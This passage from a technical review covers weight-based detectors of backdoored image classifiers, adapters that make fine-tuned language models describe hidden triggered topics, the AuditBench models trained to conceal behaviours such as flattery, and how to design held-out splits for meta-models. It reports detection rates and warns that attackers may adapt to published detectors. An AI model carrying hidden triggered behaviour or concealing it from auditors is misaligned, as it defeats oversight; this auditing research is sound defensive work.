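### Near-perfect scores on familiar attacks

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do use altered examples, but they make the two pipelines as similar as possible by pairing each backdoored ResNet-18 with the clean twin described earlier. They also keep twins in the same part of the train-test split, so no detector is tested on the twin of a network it was trained on. The three attacks are BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and the last two have less conspicuous triggers.

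The table shows AUROC and recall, averaged over three training runs. AUROC is the probability that a detector assigns a higher score to a random backdoored network than to a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags at its threshold.

| Detector | BadNets: AUROC | BadNets: recall | Blended: AUROC | Blended: recall | WaNet: AUROC | WaNet: recall |
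|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.775 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.997 | 0.894 |
| Flat graph model | 0.977 | 0.832 | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.566 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.753 |
| Hierarchical model with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The best detector misses very few cases. Layer statistics achieve an AUROC of at least 0.986 without using a graph, so most of the signal must be in the distribution of weights within each layer. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that interactions between distant layers also matter for this task, since the graph transformer, which can relate such layers directly, improves the hierarchical model.

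The twins rule out differences in hyperparameters, but poisoning also makes one class more common than the others in these training sets. With half the images poisoned, the highest share in this zoo, that class has about 55% of the labels instead of 10%. A detector that recognised the imbalance could do well here but wrongly flag a clean network trained on unbalanced data. Adding clean networks trained on equally unbalanced data would test for this.

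The test set also contains too few backdoored networks to measure miss rates precisely. On Blended, the flat graph model flagged every network as backdoored and was right 9.2% of the time, so about one test network in eleven has this backdoor. The clean networks in the test set come from 240 training runs, which implies roughly 24 backdoored runs. If a detector missed none of 24 independent backdoored networks, its true miss rate could be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence).

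### Unfamiliar attacks and architectures

Three of the four tasks train and test a detector on a single attack, and the fourth trains and tests on all three, so no detector is tested on an attack it wasn't trained on. In the fourth task the detector also has to name the attack, and layer statistics put 96% of the networks in the right category. About 77% of the test networks are clean, so a detector that recognised every backdoor but only guessed the attack would be right for about 77 + 23/3 ≈ 85%. This shows that the attacks leave different traces, so a detector trained on one could miss another. The attacks may also share a trace, and training on two of them and testing on the third would show whether a detector can use it.

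Architecture also affects the trace a backdoor leaves in the weights. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes linear weight analysis as an efficient and scalable way to detect backdoors across diverse architectures. It also says that backdoors may cause pronounced changes in shallow networks, but subtler ones spread over many layers in deep networks. A detector that has learned to look for a large change in one layer might therefore miss the backdoor in a deep network. Both statements can hold if each architecture gets its own trained detector, but then only the method carries over between architectures, not the detector.

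The same report adds that backdoors are easier to detect in a network that uses its full capacity, where their changes are harder to mask. If so, a zoo of small networks with barely enough capacity for their task would make detection look easier than it is for large networks with spare capacity.

Some earlier detectors had similar problems, even though they read a network's responses to chosen inputs instead of its weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes one trained on many networks, for example 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored ones, with varied triggers and attack goals. Even so, a detector built for CIFAR-10 networks cannot determine whether an MNIST network is backdoored. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) compares two such detectors, one trained on triggers drawn from a broad random distribution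 and the other on a fixed set of patterns. The broad distribution should make the detector less dependent on the details of any one trigger, but it still covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

Real attackers may also adapt to a detector. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that publishing a detector may help people design attacks that evade it, and that a negative result doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. In ordinary property prediction, by contrast, nobody chooses networks from outside the training zoo to make the meta-model fail.

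### When backdoors are rare

A change in the mix of labels can make a detector much less useful even if the traces stay exactly the same. In the BadNets test, layer statistics miss 22.5% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flag about 0.9% of the clean ones (the second figure follows from the accuracy of 97.1%). Now apply the same detector to a hypothetical hub of 100,000 networks, 100 of which have this backdoor:

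| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 78 | 22 |
| Clean | About 900 | About 99,000 |

Only about 8% of the networks flagged on the hub are backdoored, compared with 89% of those flagged in the test set. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the proportion of backdoored networks. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but setting it reliably requires many clean networks that resemble those on the hub.

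### Adapters that report fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues train adapters that make a fine-tuned language model describe in words what it was trained on, which gives more detail than detecting whether the model was altered. In their hidden-topic experiment, each fine-tuned model refers to its own topic only when a trigger is present, and the adapter is tested on topics that were not in its training set.

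Another language model graded the answers from 1 (minimal relation to the true topic) to 5 (practically the same). The adapter scored 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned models without the adapter scored 1.21, and having a second model guess the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an idealized version of the 20-question method in which the questioner already knows the trigger.

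Goel and colleagues then varied how they made the test models. With two kinds of trigger absent from training, the adapter still scored 4.66 and 4.58. It was trained only on variants with a rank-1 LoRA but also worked well for higher ranks. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, performance remained strong for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters but fell for a Qwen model of the same size, where it was still useful.

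In a second experiment, they fine-tuned 8,860 variants on invented news stories. Each variant saw 100 stories about one event, and the adapter had to state the headline they were based on. An adapter trained on 8,760 of these variants did very well on the other 100. But an adapter trained for either experiment was essentially useless in the other, even though both experiments used language models fine-tuned with LoRA.

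An adapter can therefore generalize to new topics and triggers while remaining specific to one way of producing variants. All the hidden-topic variants learned the persona of a fan of something from data generated in the same way, so the adapter only has to identify the topic. It also never trains on a model without a hidden topic, so it has no training examples where the correct answer is "none". An auditor would need to test it on ordinary fine-tuned models before trusting a topic it names.

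### Shifts in rank, learning rate and training length

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, examined such adapters under further shifts and tried to make them more robust. Their method extends the MixUp augmentation described earlier from neural fields to language models. It creates additional training models by averaging two fine-tuned variants of the same base checkpoint in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Because both variants start from the same base, the average usually keeps some of each one's behaviour. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses for producing the descriptions of the two variants, the adapter's loss on the merged model is

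L = λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂

For longer descriptions, a language model instead combines the two into one, which becomes the target.

Boëlle and colleagues repeated the hidden-topic experiment on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. They also built a zoo of models fine-tuned on 987 natural-language tasks, such as translation between two particular languages. The table gives grades from 1 to 5, averaged over ten trained adapters:

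| Test | Rank in training | Rank in testing | Original adapter | With merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 1 | 1 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Hidden topics | 1 | 4 | 4.57 | 4.67 |
| Hidden topics | 1 | 64 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Language tasks | 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| Language tasks | 1 | 64 | 3.89 | 4.19 |
| Language tasks | 16 | 1 | 4.63 | 4.82 |
| Language tasks | 16 | 16 | 4.64 | 4.87 |
| Language tasks | 16 | 64 | 4.63 | 4.89 |
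| Language tasks | 64 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| Language tasks | 64 | 64 | 4.60 | 4.84 |

The hidden-topic test uses topics that are new to the adapter, whereas the language-task test uses tasks it has already seen. For the latter, Boëlle and colleagues split the data for each of 90 tasks in half, fine-tuned one model on each half, and used one model for training the adapter and the other for testing it. Because the test model's description already appears in training, the adapter can succeed by recognising which of 987 known tasks the weights resemble. The results therefore show whether it still recognises a task after the recipe has changed, not whether it can describe an unfamiliar one.

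Boëlle and colleagues call the original adapter fragile under shifts, but the evidence is weak for shifts in rank. The largest drop on hidden topics is 0.16 grades. On language tasks, the rank of the training models matters far more than the rank of the test models, which has little effect. Adapters trained on rank-1 models score about 3.9 whatever the test rank, compared with 4.5 to 4.6 for those trained on rank-64 models. An adapter trained on low-rank models seems to learn less about the tasks in general.

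The evidence is stronger for learning rate and training length. All the training models were fine-tuned for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001. The original adapter did worse on test models with a different number of epochs or learning rate, and merged models reduced this drop in performance. The benefit of merging also grew with the number of training models, except at a learning rate of 0.00007, close to the one used in training, where the two methods improved at a similar pace. These results appear only as curves, so they can't be compared exactly with the effect of rank.

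Merging may help partly by teaching the adapter to ignore the size of the weight update. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs usually changes that size, and an adapter may have come to rely on it. As a control, Boëlle and colleagues multiplied each training model's update by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, without any merging. For language-task models of rank 16, this rescaling raised the grade from 4.64 to 4.80, while merging raised it to 4.87. Rescaling therefore gave about 70% of the gain from merging at that rank, and about a quarter at rank 1, though they describe its effect as slight. Adding random noise to the updates made almost no difference.

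### Models trained not to disclose their behaviour

AuditBench, a harder test, contains 56 models based on Qwen3-14B, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, and then trained not to admit to it. Boëlle and colleagues trained their adapters on 520 other models from Shenoy and colleagues, covering seven categories of behaviour. They asked each AuditBench model 50 questions about itself. A language model judged whether each answer would help an auditor discover the behaviour, and the share of helpful answers is the verbalization rate.

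Without merged models, the adapter quickly memorizes its training set. After about 300 training steps, when it has seen each of the 520 models about 18 times, its loss falls below 0.01 per token. At a loss of 0.01, it gives each correct token an average probability of about e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%, so it would reproduce a 25-token description word for word about 78% of the time. Performance on AuditBench peaks at about this point and then declines slightly, probably because the adapter has learned to recognise individual models, which doesn't help with new ones.

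When 75% of the training examples are merged models, the adapter improves for longer than the original adapter does. Its best verbalization rate is 4.7 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 31%. These figures imply that the rate rises from about 15% (4.7/0.31) to about 20%, so about four in five answers still give an auditor no useful lead. Comparing the best rates if anything favors the original adapter, because someone auditing unknown models would not know when to stop its training.

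AuditBench combines two ways of teaching a behaviour with two ways of training against disclosure. The rates below follow from the absolute and relative gains that Boëlle and colleagues report for each combination:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Original adapter | With merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning, rank 64 | 18% | 23% |
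| Example conversations | Preference optimization, rank 128 | 17% | 24% |
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning, rank 64 | 19% | 23% |
| Synthetic documents | Preference optimization, rank 128 | 8% | 8.5% |

On the last group, the original adapter barely improves on using no adapter, and merging adds only 0.36 points. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that the models in this group are too far from the training distribution for averaging training models to help much.

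AuditBench includes every combination of the two factors, so the table also shows that neither alone explains the failure. The adapter does as well as usual on models trained on synthetic documents with supervised fine-tuning, and on models trained on example conversations with preference optimization, even at rank 128. It fails only on models that combine synthetic documents with preference optimization. This may be because they are far from its training set, but they were also the hardest group in the original AuditBench study, so they may be hard to audit by any method. Training an adapter on models made with the same combination would help separate these explanations. If it still failed, a lack of similar training examples could not be the whole problem.

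How useful a 20% verbalization rate is depends on how the successes are distributed across models. If every model had an independent 20% chance of answering each question helpfully, ten questions would produce at least one helpful answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. An auditor would still have to pick out about two helpful answers from about eight misleading or empty ones. If instead a fifth of the models always answered helpfully and the rest never did, asking more questions would not help.

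The 56 models cover only 14 behaviours, and the six adapters trained for each method measure only the variation between training runs, so it is unclear how the results would change with other behaviours. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 89 of 100 sampled answers, compared with 96 or 97 in the easier tests. Judging errors that affect both methods equally would cancel out in the comparison, but the absolute rates are less certain.

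### Narrow fine-tuning makes cleaner examples

Purpose-built models may be easier to read than most fine-tuned models because each has learned one narrow behaviour. In the hidden-topic zoo, nearly all of the weight change encodes a single topic and its trigger. Companies often fine-tune a model for many purposes, so an unwanted behaviour may account for only a small part of the weight change.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the part of the weight change that encodes the behaviour, and let b be everything else, in an unrelated direction and k times as large. The cosine similarity between the full change and s is then

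cos(s + b, s) = 1/√(1 + k²)

If b is negligible, the similarity is close to 1. If b is five times as large as s, the similarity falls to 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. A detector trained only on narrow models has no training examples in which the trace is mixed with so much other material, and testing it on equally narrow held-out models will not expose this weakness.

Merging two models partly fixes this. In an equal average of two unrelated changes of the same size, each has a similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the result, so the adapter has to recognise both behaviours in diluted form. Lowering the similarity to 0.20 would require averaging about 26 such changes. An alternative would be to combine each narrow change with a large, ordinary fine-tuning run on the same base checkpoint, and to include ordinary runs with no added behaviour as negative examples. Boëlle and colleagues also recommend adding models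 from more varied fine-tuning procedures, because averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the training set.

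## Designing held-out splits that test generalization

The simplest way to test a meta-model is to keep a random share of the zoo's networks out of its training and score its predictions on them. This works only if the networks are independent, but many zoos contain siblings, which share a recipe, a training run or a parent model.

### Siblings on both sides of a split

Unterthiner and colleagues noticed the problem in the 2019 study by Yiding Jiang and others that supplied the 216 ResNets discussed earlier. Jiang and others predicted the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) from the distances between training images and the boundaries between classes, but did not keep the three seeds of each recipe on the same side of the split. The variance of the gap is about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differ only in seed and about 10⁻³ among all networks, or standard deviations of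 roughly 0.3 and 3.2 percentage points.

A meta-model that recognises a test network's sibling can therefore return the sibling's gap as its prediction. Both gaps scatter independently around the average for their recipe, so the squared error is on average twice the variance between siblings:

R² ≈ 1 − (2 × 10⁻⁵)/10⁻³ = 0.98

Under a random 80/20 split, the probability that both of a test network's siblings also land in the test set is 0.2² = 4%, so 96% of test networks have at least one sibling in the training set. Even if the meta-model guessed the mean for the other 4%, its R² would be about 0.94.

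The split made this score possible, but that does not mean the split produced the 2019 study's results. The study used a linear predictor, which has little capacity to memorize individual networks, whereas a deep meta-model has much more.

Siblings need not share exactly the same training data either. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect a similar leak in a study by Yak and others, who trained networks with the same hyperparameters on several versions of an artificial dataset, each generated with a different seed.

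Checkpoints from the same run are also related. With five checkpoints per run and a random 80/20 split of checkpoints, 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% of test checkpoints have another checkpoint from the same run in the training set. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore keep each run's checkpoints in the same split.

In the fixed-size ViT zoo, splitting by run can still put networks trained with the same recipe in both the training and test sets. Five base checkpoints, 48 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and two optimizers make 480 recipes. Each recipe has one or two seeds and there are 728 networks, so 248 recipes have a second seed, and 496 networks (68%) have a sibling trained with the same recipe. With 70% of runs in training, about 0.68 × 0.70 = 48% of the test networks should have a sibling in the training set. Siblings are especially similar because they also start from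 the same pretrained weights. Assigning whole recipes to each split would keep siblings together without losing any networks.

It would not separate fine-tuned relatives, though. A random split of this zoo puts descendants of all five base checkpoints on both sides, and every method collapsed on an unseen parent, which showed how much the good scores had depended on that overlap. The safe procedure is to decide which shared origin matters, give each network a family label, and assign whole families to one side. The same applies to cross-validation folds, because putting siblings in different folds favours whichever version of the meta-model memorizes best.

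### Stronger splits on one grid

Take a hypothetical zoo that crosses 3 optimizers, 3 initialization schemes, 4 datasets and 5 widths, with 10 seeds each. It has 180 recipes and 1,800 networks. The table lists ways to split it, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Held out | Test networks | Training networks | A rule that can pass without reading quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 360 | 1,440 | Copy the accuracy of a sibling |
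| 36 whole recipes | 360 | 1,440 | Add up the typical effects of the settings |
| One dataset | 450 | 1,350 | Prefer the settings that worked on the other datasets |
| One optimizer–initialization pair | 200 | 1,600 | Add up the effects, if they really are additive |
| The largest width | 360 | 1,440 | Continue a trend from the smaller widths |
| A zoo made by others | All of that zoo | 1,800 | Rely on habits that both groups of researchers share |

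**Holding out whole recipes** removes sibling leakage, so a meta-model that passes this test does more than recognise near-copies. But the split leaves every other shortcut intact. Each recipe has 11 neighbours that differ from it in a single setting (2 other optimizers, 2 other schemes, 3 other datasets and 4 other widths), and on average almost 9 of them are in training. If Adam networks are better than SGD networks in the training recipes, they will usually be better in the held-out recipes too.

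**One value of a factor.** Holding out a dataset tests whether the meta-model's rule still works on networks trained on different data. The optimizers, schemes and widths are all familiar, so a meta-model can still score well by recognising a good training recipe, as in the transfer tests on the Small CNN Zoo. Holding out each of the four datasets in turn gives only four observations about new datasets, however many networks each contains. It is better to report all four scores, because an average would hide how much they differ.

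**An unseen combination.** Here every single setting is familiar and only the pairing is new. Suppose the average accuracies are:

| | He initialization | Glorot initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Held out | 60% |
| SGD | 58% | 50% |

A meta-model that reads the training recipe and adds up the effects of optimizer and initialization predicts 58 + 60 − 50 = 68% for Adam with He. If Adam gains little from He initialization and the true average is 61%, the prediction is 7 points too high. A meta-model that detects how good the network is would not make this mistake. But if the true average is 68%, the two meta-models get the same score. A recipe-only predictor's error on the held-out pair is therefore worth checking before drawing conclusions from a pass.

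A harsher version trains on only three pairs, with each optimizer always using its own initialization scheme, and tests on the other six. That leaves 600 training networks and 1,200 test networks. The two factors are completely confounded in training, so a meta-model that relied on the wrong one will fail on the test pairs. Of the splits here, this comes closest to a direct test for shortcuts.

A split can hold out a value inside the training range or beyond it. If the widths are 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, holding out 32 tests interpolation and holding out 128 tests extrapolation. Passing the second test is evidence that the meta-model generalizes to one further doubling of width, but only weak evidence that it would generalize to a network a hundred times wider. Performance can fall sharply with distance from the training range, and a single score for all larger networks would hide this. On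 the larger ViTs of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the hierarchical model has an R² of 0.50 for those up to 1.5 times the size of the largest training network, but only 0.05 for the whole set, which extends to almost 1.8 times.

As with those ViTs, this split can shift the labels as well as the weights. Scoring the wide networks whose accuracies fall within the training range separately helps distinguish the effects of the two shifts.

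Another test uses a zoo that other researchers trained. They use different software, preprocessing and stopping rules, and many of these differences aren't recorded. Good performance on such a zoo is strong evidence that the meta-model generalizes, because nobody chose what would change. For the same reason, it is hard to tell what caused a failure, so this test works best after the controlled ones.

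Zoos from different research groups can share base checkpoints. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues took two of their five base checkpoints from Falk and colleagues' pretrained ViTs. Anyone who trained a meta-model on one zoo and tested it on the other would have to exclude the models derived from those two checkpoints, so that no test model shared a parent with a training model.

### Measures that control for the recipe

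A split determines which networks a meta-model is tested on. Researchers can also change which of those networks they compare with one another, often without new training. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), a later study than the one with the sibling problem, developed two ways of doing this. It tested which of more than 40 complexity measures, numbers meant to indicate how well a network generalizes, predict the generalization gap. The study used every combination of seven settings with three values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10.

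They also stopped training at a fixed training loss instead of a fixed epoch. Otherwise, they argue, one could predict the gap from how far training had progressed. The small remaining differences in loss still correlated with the gap (τ = 0.15). A zoo of checkpoints saved at fixed epochs does not control for training loss.

Their granulated τ compares only networks that differ in one setting. For setting i, sort the zoo into groups in which everything else is the same, compute τ in each group, and average over the m_i groups:

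ψ_i = (1/m_i) · Σ τ(group)

The overall score is the average over the n settings:

Ψ = (1/n) · Σ ψ_i

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives a small example of scoring the learning rate. Fixing the batch size at 64 and the optimizer as SGD leaves two networks, whose τ is 1 if their predicted order is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other combinations of batch size and optimizer bring the total to four pairs. If three are in the right order, ψ for the learning rate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. In the grid of 1,800 networks, ψ for width would average over 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 360 groups of five networks.

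Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. In their zoo, it would have an ordinary τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11, because it is useless for six of the seven settings. The path norm, a real measure in their study, has almost the same τ (0.373) but a Ψ of 0.311.

Networks that differ in one setting often generalize about equally well, so even a very good predictor has a modest Ψ. Jiang and colleagues show this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gaps. The noisy gaps have a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. A noisy copy of the labels is a useful reference for any zoo because it gives the expected score of a predictor with a given typical error.

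A serious limitation of granulated τ is that it can expose a meta-model that relies on one or two training settings, but not one that recognises all of them. Jiang and colleagues wrote down, for each of seven settings, the order in which its values are generally believed to improve generalization, such as larger learning rates being better. These orders alone achieve a ψ between −0.06 and 0.97, depending on the setting. A rule that combined them all would have a Ψ equal to the average of the seven ψ values, 0.59. That is higher than the 0.52 of one of the best measures in the study, although the rule uses no information from the weights. Jiang and colleagues call granulated τ only a small step towards finding causes.

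Their other measure is conditional mutual information. Take two networks and let V_F be +1 if the meta-model predicts a higher value for the first and −1 otherwise. Let V_y be the same for the true values. Choose a set S of settings whose values are known, and let s run over their combinations. The predicted order then carries this much information about the true one:

I(V_F; V_y | S) = Σ_s p(s) · Σ p(V_F, V_y | s) · log [ p(V_F, V_y | s) / (p(V_F | s) · p(V_y | s)) ]

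The inner sum runs over the four combinations of signs. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest on predicting generalization, uses the same measure and estimates the probabilities by counting within groups of networks that share the values in S. Dividing by the uncertainty about the true order,

H(V_y | S) = −Σ_s p(s) · Σ p(V_y | s) · log p(V_y | s)

gives a score between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues compute it for every S with at most two settings and keep the lowest. If the predictions are informative only because they reveal, say, the depth, the score drops towards zero once S includes depth.

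The numbers take some getting used to. If both orders are equally common and a meta-model gets a share p of the pairs right, whichever order is the true one, the score is

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This score is 0.53 when 90% of pairs are right, 0.28 at 80% and only 0.03 at 60%. It is also 0.53 when 10% are right, because a consistently reversed ranking is just as informative. For example, a measure based on spectral norms has a τ of −0.54, so it ranks networks largely backwards, yet it has more conditional information than the other norm-based measures in the same comparison. Reports should therefore always give the direction of the ranking alongside the score. Most of the spectral measure's information comes from depth, since its score is 0.08 when S contains depth and between 0.20 and 0.28 when S contains any other single setting.

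Jiang and colleagues could not include all seven settings in S, because each group would then have contained a single network, with nothing to compare it to. A zoo with several seeds per recipe makes it possible to include them all. The grid has 180 groups of ten siblings, which gives 8,100 pairs in which both networks have the same recipe. A meta-model that only recognises recipes would get half of these right. This is the cleanest comparison available, provided that the siblings differ in accuracy. If most of the difference in measured accuracy comes from the choice of test images, as in the seed-only ResNet-18 zoo, even a good meta-model would score close to chance.

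How one averages over groups can also change the result. On familiar ViT parents, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report that layer statistics have an R² of 0.804 after each parent's average accuracy is subtracted, but an average τ within a parent of only 0.600. A parent whose descendants differ widely in accuracy dominates the R², while the average τ counts all four parents equally, including the one whose descendants the meta-model could not rank at all.

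### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging altogether. In their view, a theory of generalization should give reasonable predictions in every setting it claims to cover, so they judge each measure by its worst result. If 𝓕 is a family of environments, such as changes to one setting with everything else fixed, the robust error is

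sup over e in 𝓕 of E_e[error]

Here the error is 1 when a measure puts two networks in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs, which varied in width, depth, learning rate and training-set size on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. No measure did better than a coin flip in its worst case. Every measure, including those that did well on average, got the direction wrong every time under some change.

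The average hid a pattern in the failures. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any of them. Norm-based measures did best on changes in learning rate. A meta-model's developer would learn more from a breakdown like this than from the mean or the maximum.

The maximum is also very sensitive to noise. The grid has 36 combinations of optimizer, scheme and dataset, and four steps from one width to the next, which makes 144 environments with ten pairs of networks each (one per seed). If a meta-model orders 90% of pairs correctly everywhere, the chance of at least four mistakes in ten independent pairs is 1.3%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 144 environments is about 84%. The worst environment would then probably show an error rate of 40% or more, even though it is no harder than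 the others. Before calling an environment a failure, one should train more seeds there and check whether the result repeats.

### Baselines and a target with a known formula

A score on a held-out split is hard to interpret without a simple baseline on the same split. A recipe-only predictor, which receives the recorded settings and no weights, shows how much of the label the recipe can explain. On an unseen dataset it cannot predict the overall level of accuracy, but it can still rank networks by optimizer, scheme and width. If a meta-model does no better than this baseline, its score is no evidence that it uses anything beyond the recipe. Even a meta-model that does better may still be using a more convenient description of the recipe, so comparisons between siblings are still necessary.

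A baseline that uses layer statistics shows whether the meta-model needs its more detailed input. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also trained meta-models to predict a ResNet-18's errors on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. With 10% of the training networks, layer statistics gave the best τ (0.847), compared with 0.839 for the best hierarchical model and 0.808 for a flat graph. With all the training networks, the hierarchical models led by less than 0.01. Without the baseline, readers would probably have attributed most of this performance to the graph.

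Removing one part of a meta-model at a time helps to locate the source of an improvement. With 10% of the training networks, layer statistics reached a τ of 0.677 in predicting accuracy on the same zoo, and the hierarchical model reached 0.850. A version of the hierarchical model that pooled each layer without passing messages between neurons reached 0.851. The hierarchical model's advantage over layer statistics must therefore come from how it summarises layers and relates them to one another, since message passing between neurons made no detectable contribution.

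The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, because beating a hastily tuned linear model would be very weak evidence that the new method is better. Unterthiner and colleagues tried 1,000 sets of hyperparameters for every combination of predictor, input and dataset.

When a meta-model fails under shift, it may be unclear whether accuracy has become unpredictable or the meta-model cannot handle the new networks at all. A label with a known formula helps to separate these. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use a number related to a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. For a ResNet-18, it is

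f*(W) = σ(W_first) · Π_b (s_b + Π_ℓ σ(W_b,ℓ)) · σ(W_last)

where σ is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, b runs over the residual blocks and ℓ over the layers in a block. The term s_b belongs to the shortcut connection around a block and is 1 when that connection simply copies its input. With one block of two layers, for example, spectral norms of 2 for the first layer, 3 and 2 inside the block and 1.5 for the last layer give 2 × (1 + 3 × 2) × 1.5 = 21.

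The convolutional filters have to be reshaped into matrices first, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound. That doesn't matter here, because the formula still gives an exact label for any ResNet-18, without test images or measurement noise, and the relation between weights and label never changes. If a meta-model predicts f* well on familiar networks but badly on those with a new initialization scheme, a change in the task can't be the cause.

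One can also use the formula to break the link between the label and the training recipe. Doubling the first layer's weights in the example changes the label from 21 to 42, while the optimizer, scheme and dataset stay the same. A meta-model that had learned to infer f* from the weight decay setting would miss this change. This requires no retraining, so one can make thousands of such test cases with little compute.

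Kalogeropoulos and colleagues instead used the formula to compare meta-models with the same number of parameters on test networks from the same ResNet-18 zoo. The three-level hierarchical model needed only about a fifth of the training data to match the flat one. The formula is promising as a control for shift, but they did not test it that way. It depends on a few numbers per layer, which makes it an easier target than accuracy, so predicting it well is only a minimum requirement. The labels in their zoo have a standard deviation of about 1.2 million, and a few very large values may dominate R², so predicting the logarithm would be safer.

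### Tuning without the shifted test set

A carefully built split loses its value if somebody uses it to choose the meta-model's learning rate. Suppose 20 versions of a meta-model are equally good and their measured τ on the shifted test set varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The version with the highest measured τ will, on average, appear about 0.09 better than it is.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examines this problem for image classifiers that train on several domains, such as photographs and drawings, and then face a new one. It compares nine training methods on seven datasets, using three ways to choose hyperparameters. The first uses validation images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and chooses the settings with the best average performance on the left-out domains. The third uses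 validation images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this third method an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

The table shows accuracy in percent for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method designed to find rules that hold in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the relation between image and label differs from one domain to another:

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
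|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Across all datasets, looking at the test domain raises the accuracy of ordinary training by only about 2 points. It raises the accuracy of IRM on Colored MNIST by 18 points, which takes IRM from no better than ordinary training to clearly better. The temptation to look is therefore greatest when the relation between input and label changes, and tests for shortcuts are designed to create that change.

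When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the training domains, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. They also gave ordinary training a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and it then outperformed previously published results for more specialised methods.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. Its own oracle runs allowed 20 test-domain evaluations per method and no early stopping. In the grid of five widths, a researcher who intends to test on the largest could tune on the second largest, retrain on all four smaller widths with the chosen settings, and then score the largest once.

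Leaving out training domains did worse than ordinary validation in these experiments, even though it imitates the final test. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ordinary training loses less than a point on average when domains are left out for validation. With only a few domains, dropping one changes the training data a lot, and the settings that suit the remaining domains may not suit the full set. A zoo with four datasets has the same problem, so neither procedure is clearly better there.

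Small leaks are easy to overlook. In their test on an unseen parent, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues correctly computed the normalization statistics without the held-out networks. But they kept the hyperparameters from their main experiments, in which the zoo included descendants of that parent. This leak can only have helped the meta-models, and they still failed, so the conclusion stands. If the meta-models had succeeded, the leak would have been a reason to doubt the result.

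### Too few networks, or shifts that nobody will meet

Strict splits leave many networks unused. Suppose the test set should pair a new dataset with unfamiliar combinations of optimizer, scheme and width, of which there are 45. Training on 36 combinations with three datasets uses 1,080 networks, and testing on the other 9 with the fourth dataset uses 90. The remaining 630 networks fit in neither set.

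The loss is smaller than it looks because networks from the same recipe add little information, as with the three-seed ResNets. 360 test networks from 36 recipes may therefore provide little more information than 36 unrelated ones. A random split has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Holding out each dataset and each group of settings in turn also puts every network in the test set once, but it requires training the meta-model many times. This takes little compute for meta-models that use layer statistics and a lot for large graph models.

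Holding out one kind of network shrinks the training set, which can lower the score and make the effect of the shift look larger than it is. To control for this, one can train a second meta-model on the same number of networks, including some of the held-out kind, and test both meta-models on the same networks. Only the difference between their scores is due to the shift.

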